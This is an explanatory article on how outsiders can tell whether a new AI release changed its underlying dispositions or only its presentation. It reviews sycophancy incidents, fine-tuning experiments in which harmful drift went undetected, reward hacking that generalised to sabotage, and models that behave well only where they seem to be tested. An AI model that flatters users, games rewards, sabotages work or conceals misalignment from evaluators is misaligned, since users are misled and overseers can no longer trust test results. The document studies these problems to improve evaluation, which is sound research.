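# Telling Real Changes in an AI Model's Dispositions from Changes in How It Is Presented

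## What may have changed when a new release behaves differently

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, update the underlying language models several times a year. Updates are usually meant to make the assistant more capable, but they often also change its character, for example by making it blunter or more willing to give an opinion. People outside the company can see the change but seldom its cause. The cause matters to businesses that build products on the new version and regulators who must judge it, because it affects whether the change will hold up in untested situations.

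Suppose a new release flatters its users less than the old one. When a user submits a weak business plan, the old version calls it brilliant, and the new one points out that the plan leaves out staff costs. At least four things could explain the difference.

1. The deployment layer changed and the weights did not. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. The deployment layer is everything the provider sets around them, such as standing instructions and filters. Someone may simply have told the same model to go easy on the praise.
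2. The weights changed, but only the manner did. The model has dropped the compliments and still goes along with whatever the user wants.
3. The weights changed, and so did conduct across situations. The model now tells people unwelcome things whether it is chatting, reviewing code or running an errand.
4. Conduct changed only where the model takes itself to be tested. Everywhere else the flattery goes on as before.

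Nothing stops two of these from being true at once.

### How companies build an assistant

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict how text continues, using a vast collection of books, articles, code and web forums. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting human writing takes some grasp of human characters. In one example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, the model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. Pre-training produces a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice.

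Post-training then adjusts the weights to make the model good at writing the assistant's side of a conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour.

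Some of this work is character training, which Interconnects' *Character training* defines as training for the manner of a response rather than its content. In an interview that Interconnects quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that the company's staff write down traits, and the model then generates questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait.

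The last layer is deployment. Its best-known part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider, or a business building on the model, places before the user's messages. The layer also includes filters, routing between models, and settings for reasoning and for the randomness of answers. Changing the system prompt requires no training, and Interconnects calls it the easiest way to change a model's character quickly. A company that wants less flattery can therefore change a reward signal or add a sentence to the prompt, and the results may look much the same from outside.

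### Three checks on the flattery example

To help tell the explanations apart, a tester can remove the system prompt from both versions, disguise the test as ordinary use, or switch from chat to agent work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program and reporting back.

| Explanation | Remove the system prompt | Move from chat to agent work | Disguise the test |
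|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deployment layer only | The difference disappears, if the prompt caused it | The difference appears only where the new layer applies | The difference remains |
| 2. Manner only | The difference remains | Compliments stay rare, but the model still approves flawed plans and reports the success the user hoped for | The difference remains |
| 3. Conduct across situations | The difference remains | The model also objects to flawed plans and reports its failures | The difference remains |
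| 4. Conduct under test only | The difference remains | The result depends on whether the task looks like a test | The difference shrinks or disappears |

The checks are less conclusive than the table suggests. Filters and routing can remain after a prompt is removed, and a question with no instructions around it may look like a test to the model. A more capable model can also seem more candid. If it notices the missing staff costs, it will praise the plan less than a model that overlooks them, even if both are equally eager to please. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities) and measures the two separately. To compare flattery, a tester would want plans whose flaws both versions can find.

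Several of these explanations applied to ChatGPT within one week in April 2025. On Friday the 25th, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the model became markedly more flattering. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question on Saturday, early on Monday and again on Wednesday would probably have seen the flattery decrease twice, first because the system prompt had changed while the weights stayed the same, and then because the weights had changed.

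The public accounts pointed to different layers as well. Willison (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who blamed a system message with unintended effects, and compared leaked copies of the prompt; the earlier copy told the model to adapt to the user's tone. Three days later OpenAI gave an early assessment that put the blame on training, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company had wanted to improve the model's "default personality", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and that sounds like manner. But the update also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, which is conduct. (Controlled experiments confirm that training for manner can alter conduct.)

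OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

### Who can see what

Not everyone can run these checks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access, which a company deploying someone else's model typically has, covers the deployment, including logs and the system prompts in use. White-box access, which the model's owner typically has, covers the weights, the checkpoints (saved states of the weights) and the training data.

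The middle term, "grey-box", is ambiguous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. A tester who can read the system prompts could largely confirm or rule out a change in the deployment layer, but one who has only those probabilities could not. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone which explanations a tester could examine.

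People who use the app may not know that a new version has arrived. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI silently rolled out Grok 4.1 to users over two weeks, and Interconnects describes a large, chirpy change in GPT-4o's personality in February 2025 that OpenAI barely documented. Paying customers of an API, the interface through which programs query a model, can usually write their own system prompt and repeat a question as often as they can afford. But they request the model by an identifier, and the provider can change what that identifier returns without renaming it.

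Testers under contract sometimes get more access than ordinary users, such as a version without safety filters, but they may have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users.

The developer can look up whether the weights changed, but it must experiment like everyone else to find out whether the new weights changed the model's manner, changed its conduct or made it better at recognising tests. The developer also misses some behaviour that others see. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that may never emerge in controlled testing.

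### What a disposition is, and why tests cannot prove one

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones nobody has tested. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard for a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the simplest analysis of such properties, in which a thing is fragile if it would break when struck, and then gives counterexamples to it.

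A system prompt that forbids praise can hide a model's disposition to flatter, much as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck. A prompt that demands constant enthusiasm can do the reverse and produce flattery in a model that is not disposed to flatter. Similarly, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound and tore the dish apart on hearing it. The worst case for a tester is a model that stops flattering only when tested. It resembles a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes it go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so every test finds the wire dead even though it is live between tests.

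Philosophers disagree about whether the packed glass is still disposed to break when struck. Some say it is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. David Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, so two identical glasses are equally fragile whatever surrounds them. The same dispute arises when a release differs from the last one only in its system prompt. A user of the app can fairly say that the product has become less disposed to flatter, while a business that runs the same weights under its own instructions may get the old flattery back. In Lewis's spirit, questions about a model's underlying dispositions are questions about its weights. Some measuring tools do not isolate the weights. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity, so a position on that scale describes the model together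 with its instructions.

Knowing exactly how a model behaves in one setting may not be enough to predict how it will behave in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) for an idealised agent that pursues a measurable goal and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it was observed. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Among ordinary patients, A succeeds in two cases out of five and B in three, so the AI picks B. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

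Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observable in ordinary patients, including how often each outcome occurs with each blood pressure, but make different predictions for the new patients. Under the first model, B would succeed in four cases out of five and A in one, while under the second, A would succeed in four and B in two. Whether the AI stays with B or switches to A depends on which model it has learned, and no number of additional ordinary patients would reveal which.

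The same work shows that an observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new setting, and that this is more likely the more often the new condition already occurred in the old setting. Tests therefore narrow the range of what a model might do, mostly near the conditions they covered. Language models are messier than the idealised agent, which does not make them easier to predict.

One candid verdict on a business plan is weak evidence of a model's dispositions. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, lists several possible sources of the same well-behaved answer, including a stable grasp of the value at stake, a habit tied to the cues of an evaluation, and strategic deception. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, add that a model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly overconfident. They want testers to vary the conditions systematically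 and build a profile, though other researchers doubt that such profiles reflect traits.

### Whether anything lies beneath the character

A persona is the character a model displays: its tone, manner, stated opinions and self-description. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Like a character in a novel, the Assistant has beliefs, preferences and goals as well as a tone of voice, and these largely determine the responses users get. This account casts doubt on the idea that a change in a model's manner is a change of persona while a change in its conduct is a change of disposition.

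Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from odd side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the code implies about the character writing it. Someone who inserts insecure code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request is following instructions. By the same reasoning, training on candid answers could teach a model that the Assistant is honest, or merely that it is curt, and the model would then behave that way in other situations.

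Measurements inside models give the account some support. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion as detectably as their post-trained versions do, so post-training had not created that encoding. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which the same internal directions carried a trait whether it came from a prompt or from further training. If that holds generally, a new system prompt and new weights can change behavior through the same internal directions.

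*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories whose characters had distinctive habits, such as talking like a pirate after someone was rude to them. The ordinary Assistant took on the habits of the more helpful character more strongly, but a system prompt for a sarcastic persona could bring out those of the sarcastic character. Removing the system prompt therefore exposes only the default character, and the same weights may hold others. By contrast, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that an internal feature that makes a model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four other personas tested. This tendency seems to persist when the character changes, although the feature was typically more active for the Assistant.

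Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, which is still an open question. At one end, the model is like an operating system with no goals of its own, and everything purposeful comes from the character running on it. On this view, a thorough change in the character would be a change in dispositions, with nothing further to uncover. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. The Assistant could then become scrupulously candid without any change in the creature's own dispositions.

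On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then mislead the user even though Bob truthfully says he does not know, and researchers who studied either character's honesty would find nothing wrong.

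One experiment counts against the strictest operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water, and let the model continue the user's sentence. The model had the coin land on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning script 1%. Across many variants of the set-up, the base model typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text written in the user's voice. Both the shoggoth view and a looser operating-system view can explain this.

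Critics expect the account to fit less well as reinforcement learning grows. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that long reasoning relies on machinery unrelated to character, such as drafting several answers and picking the best. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) take personas more seriously, treating them as coherent, repeatable profiles of dispositions with a mechanical basis in the model. On their reading, the persona itself could be what has the dispositions, in which case "only the persona changed" would no longer imply that the change was shallow.

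Whichever of these views is right, the distinction between surface and underlying changes still holds as a matter of degree. If a new release flatters users less, but editing one prompt can undo this, the change is near the surface. It is deeper if it persists under other prompts, in agent work, when the model plays characters other than its default, and in tests the model does not recognise as tests.

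## Experiments in which the change was made on purpose

Outsiders who compare two releases see a difference and have to guess at the cause. Researchers can also change a model themselves, so that they know the cause, and then find out which tests detect the change. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples.

### A known dose of bad advice

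Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately changed the dispositions of two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no such phase. The training sets contained the same 6,000 medical questions with answers and differed only in the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which ranged from none to all.

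The baseline was the version trained only on correct answers rather than the original model, because fine-tuning alters a model even when the content is harmless. After training on only correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's, with its reasoning switched off, fell by 31 points.

The main test, which was unrelated to medicine, measured self-interest by checking whether the model turned down chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. Kaplan prepared 30 questions, and another language model worded each one six ways, giving 180 prompts. A language-model classifier then sorted the replies. Only a clear "no" to the extra power counted as aligned, so hedging lowered the score. Two other sets of questions tested whether the model accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

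Language models rarely answer a question the same way twice, so Kaplan ran a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. In 2 of 40 cases the difference was statistically significant by the usual test, which is roughly what chance would produce. A 3-point gap between a single test of an old release and a single test of a new one may therefore be only random variation.

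Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable drift, the smallest real change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance fluctuation in a measured difference. A measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. But a real change of exactly that size would produce a significant result only half the time, because the measurement is as likely to fall below the real change as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the real change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which brings the total to 2.8.

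For Qwen with reasoning on, the standard error was about 1.14 points, so the minimum detectable drift was 2.8 × 1.14, or 3.2 points. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, and the minimum detectable drift for one typical comparison was 8.0 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so reducing 8 points to 5 would take (8/5)², or 2.56, times as many stems, which is about 77 instead of 30. A better classifier would have helped much less, because most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models.

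The table gives the main results for Qwen. Changes in the self-interest score are in percentage points, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest score, reasoning on | Self-interest score, reasoning off | Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
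| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75%, the score with reasoning on moved by 1.2 points, well within the noise. A tester who used only that setting would have concluded that the training had done nothing. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower and gave harmful answers to 42% of the medical questions instead of 2%. The true rates are probably higher, since the classifier caught only 77% of answers already known to be harmful. Llama, which has no reasoning to switch off, scored 18.6 points lower at the same harmful share.

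Kaplan also measured how far the models' activations had moved along directions associated with particular traits. The measure for power-seeking rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data. At 75%, it had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful version, the same fraction as the behaviour with reasoning off. But the measure was not specific to harm. Training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the further shift from harmful content, so without the matched baseline nobody could have used it to tell a bad change from a harmless one.

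These results complicate the first of the four explanations, that only the deployment layer changed, because reasoning settings are part of that layer. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the version trained on correct advice dropped from about 97% aligned answers to 88%, and the 75% version dropped from about 95% to 57%. Suppose a provider released the 75% version with reasoning on, then switched reasoning off a month later to save money. The model's conduct would get worse without any change to its weights, and an investigator with access to the logs would correctly report a change in the deployment layer. But most of the decline would be due to the training done before release.

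### How reasoning hid the change

A few sentences of reasoning were enough to remove most of the drop in the self-interest score at 75%. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off at about that length, after 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The drop shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though the model had usually not finished reasoning.

To find out whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with filler. The first filler was a passage of the model's own reasoning about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were then about the trip, so Kaplan switched to rows of dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully. At 75%, the self-interest score was below the baseline by 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 points with either of these fillers, and 4.7 points with 256 tokens of real reasoning. The content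 therefore accounted for most of the difference between no reasoning and real reasoning. It is less certain that filler has any effect, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant, and Kaplan added these comparisons after seeing the data.

Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Or reasoning may let the developer's original safety training take effect again. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would help decide between these explanations, but Kaplan has not tried it.

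The same bad advice had no measurable effect on conduct when it was given in the prompt. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation, written as if the original Qwen had produced them, and the model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples. The model left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens. Reasoning was on throughout, however, and the 75% result is a reason to doubt that the score would have held with reasoning off.

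Both models in the experiment are small, most versions come from a single training run, and all the questions were in chat format and looked like test questions. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and did not study a real provider's updates or a model that conceals a change on purpose. It is unknown whether reasoning would hide as much in a large commercial model. The experiment does show that a sizeable change in the weights can go undetected by a carefully calibrated test because of one setting.

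### Good behaviour that stops outside the test format

Safety training can produce a similar difference between a model's behavior in chat and in agent tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to game its reward in coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The model went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave it safety training on chat-style prompts. Misconduct fell to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tasks, so a developer who tested only in chat would have missed it.

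The reasoning in that experiment also differed from what Kaplan saw. According to Kaplan, 40 to 80% of the misaligned responses in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study had misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable final answer. Kaplan found this pattern in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version of Qwen. A tester who sees only an acceptable answer therefore cannot tell whether the reasoning behind it overrode a bad inclination or covered one up.

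MacDiarmid and colleagues' model shows emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 in the insecure-code experiments mentioned earlier. Their version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

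Dubiński and colleagues, a team that includes several of the discoverers, tested remedies that developers might use. One is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dilution also failed with insecure code. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4%, but an instruction to format the answer as Python code raised the rate to 25%.

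Another remedy, training on good examples afterwards, worked better. After training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, the rate under the coding instruction fell to 0.41%. That is still about ten times the rate without the instruction, but small in absolute terms.

The team also revisited a result that supports the persona selection model: models trained on insecure code stay well behaved if the training prompts openly ask for it. GPT-4.1 did stay well behaved on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, similar to the notes in the training data. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The explicit request therefore kept the bad character from appearing by default, but at least one model had still learned it.

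### When training for manner changes conduct

In the experiments so far, the training rewarded or demonstrated bad conduct. A company that wants a friendlier assistant trains for tone and may expect conduct to stay the same.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that expectation in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

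The warm models made more errors than the originals in all four subject areas. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across tasks and models was 7.43 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

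Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether something other than warmth caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter on average, but the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. When the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of changing the weights, similar errors appeared, but they were fewer and less consistent.

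Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They ran a control that the earlier study lacked, fine-tuning three models on the same kind of conversations with unaltered replies. This did comparable or greater damage than training on warm replies. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost 14 points in mathematics after training on the unaltered replies but gained 2 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

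The two controls gave opposite results, perhaps because their set-ups differed. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and their models included two with only 8 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on larger models. Small models may suffer so much general damage that it hides the effect of tone. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also could barely have shown a decline, since Llama resisted the user's opinion only 3.7% of the time even before training.

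Their second experiment suggests that tone matters somewhat. Its training data matched the tests more closely, and the general damage was much smaller. Training on uniformly warm replies still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. When the tone varied with the task, for instance firm towards a user's mistaken opinion and warm for emotional support, one model's score rose by 20 points and the other two fell by 6 and 8.

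The effect of warmth training on safety may depend on the examples used. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary warmth training made two of four models easier to jailbreak (trick into producing harmful material). They then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were blunt and disagreeable and the assistant's replies were warm but calming. All four models became harder to jailbreak than the originals, and their replies still became warmer. The scoring was crude in one of the two safety tests, where any reply without typical refusal wording counted as harmful. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to be friendly without learning to give in to harmful requests.

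OpenAI has said it achieved something like this. In a post that Dataconomy dates to 15 August 2025, the company said it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the post as promising small touches like "Good question" and saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* remarked that the company did not explain how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy.

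The claim could well be true, and OpenAI has made progress since the April update to GPT-4o by testing for sycophancy at all. But in the post, OpenAI does not say whether it changed the weights or the system prompt, how many questions it used, or how large a rise in sycophancy its tests could have missed. It also does not say whether the simulated users were sad or mistaken, the conditions in which Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gaps. If the tests used only neutral questions, they could have missed most of the effect.

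### Asking a model to drop its character

One rough test of how deep a change goes is whether a new instruction can undo it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, applied this test to three open models and eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. They trained each model to prefer a second model's in-character replies to its own, then trained it on texts it had written in character, such as biographies of itself and conversations with itself.

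For comparison, the researchers produced the same characters with system prompts, and also by steering, which means adjusting the model's activations while it runs. They then told each model to stop role-playing and answer as its real self. A separate classifier predicted the character from each reply.

The prompted characters often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. The trained ones remained the most recognisable on average. Steering preserved the character well on two of the models and poorly on the third, Qwen 2.5 7B. In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 at recognising the character in the continuation, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had skipped the training on self-written texts.

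A new manner that persists despite such an instruction is therefore some evidence that the weights changed. The evidence is weaker for large commercial models, which may follow a system prompt more persistently than these three models, all of which had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

It also does not show that conduct changed, because the classifier recognised characters largely by how they talk. When asked where to buy steroids, Llama refused in a caring, a sarcastic and a poetic voice, and the classifier could count these refusals as coming from different characters.

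Maiya and colleagues ran standard benchmarks, which give some idea of conduct. After training to play a candid assistant that tells hard truths, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 7 points, and the other two models' scores changed by 3 points or less. Scores for the saboteur character fell by 8 to 19 points, but its description had called for misleading advice. On this evidence, training a model to talk like a truth-teller does not by itself make its answers more accurate.

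### From known changes to unknown ones

All these researchers could choose their comparisons. Kaplan had a comparison model trained on the same questions with correct answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues could compare warm replies with cold ones. A commercial release combines many changes, and only the developer could train a second version that leaves one of them out. Outsiders can still detect that conduct changed, but they will struggle to tell which part of the training caused it.

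Known changes are useful to outsiders mainly as a check on the tests. If a test misses a model whose training answers were three-quarters harmful, its clean result for a new release means little. Several ordinary choices can make a test miss such things, even when the developer has no wish to hide anything:

- Averaging over many traits. In a preliminary run, Kaplan covered seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score moved by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.
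- Discarding unfinished replies. In the main experiments, when Qwen ran out of tokens, Kaplan asked again. In a later experiment that cut long reasoning short and made the model answer, a drop of about 4 points appeared at 75%, even with a generous allowance for reasoning.
- Asking too few questions about rare behaviour. By Kaplan's calculation, detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

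Default settings are also a reasonable choice, since most customers use them, but reporting a result without the setting can mislead. Kaplan found that, with reasoning on, any change in the 75% version's self-interest was within about 3 points. Omitting "with reasoning on" would make that statement badly misleading.

Testing more settings helps, but some triggers are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model does not learn to behave that way in general. Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude. In one experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. Some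 often did when the system prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character. Someone who had not seen the training data would have little reason to try that prompt. The developer, who has seen the data, can choose test prompts that resemble it or prompts that do not.

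## What models say about themselves in questionnaires

The easiest way to compare two releases is to ask each one to describe itself. Psychologists do this with people using inventories, lists of statements such as "I worry about things" that a person rates, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers now give the same inventories to language models. They typically send each statement in a fresh conversation, tell the model to reply with a number, and average the ratings for each trait. The most widely used inventories cover the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Others cover values, moral views or attitudes to risk.

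A changed questionnaire score is the evidence about a new release most closely tied to presentation, because a model's description of itself is part of its persona. A model can start agreeing that it tells people unwelcome truths without ever doing so. The score is also easy to change. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that giving models a persona shifted their self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on their behavior.

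### Answering habits that look like traits

A respondent may favour one end of the scale regardless of the statement. To catch this, many inventories include reverse-keyed statements, such as "I keep my cool" in a test of neuroticism. An anxious person agrees that they worry and disagrees that they keep their cool, while someone who favours the high end of the scale agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate trait from habit. On a five-point scale, let F be a respondent's average rating of the ordinary statements and R the average rating of the reversed ones. In their model, F is the trait plus the response bias, and R is 6 minus the trait, plus the same bias. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

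- trait = 3 + (F − R)/2
- bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Suppose an old release averages 4 on both ordinary and reversed statements, and a new one averages 3 on both. The trait estimate is 3 for each release, and only the bias changes, from 1 to 0. But an inventory with only ordinary statements would show neuroticism falling from 4 to 3. One with only reversed statements, which testers score by subtracting from 6, would show it rising from 2 to 3. The new release would seem calmer or more anxious than the old one depending on which statements the inventory used.

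Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. If respondents differ mainly in a trait, those who agree more with items describing it should agree less with items describing its opposite, so the two scores should correlate negatively. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The share of the variation between respondents that is due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, this share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models, so the trait itself accounts for at most 19% of the differences between models.

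They then added 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In these tasks, an item is "reversed" when the risky option is labelled A instead of B. Models' answers looked consistent on measures where nearly all the items pointed the same way. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero for both tasks and questionnaires. The correlation between a measure's share of reversed items and its consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. For models, it stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 under ten ways of presenting the items, such as keeping earlier items visible or listing the options in the opposite order.

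These figures describe differences among many models, most of them open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item in the personality inventory. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones. If post-training makes all assistants similarly agreeable, there is also little trait variation to find. Still, Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable within one kind of measure. A score can therefore be repeatable and pass a null test while measuring only how the model uses the scale.

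### Claims compared with conduct

Balanced statements remove the habit, but the remaining answers may still be wrong. One possible reason is that human inventories include items that do not apply to a chatbot, such as enjoying parties. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were highly repeatable and formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

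To measure conduct, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the model judges agreed fairly well about how the 25 models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-ratings correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, even though people rated that trait most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but a sample of 25 models is too small to rule out a true correlation of zero, and self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

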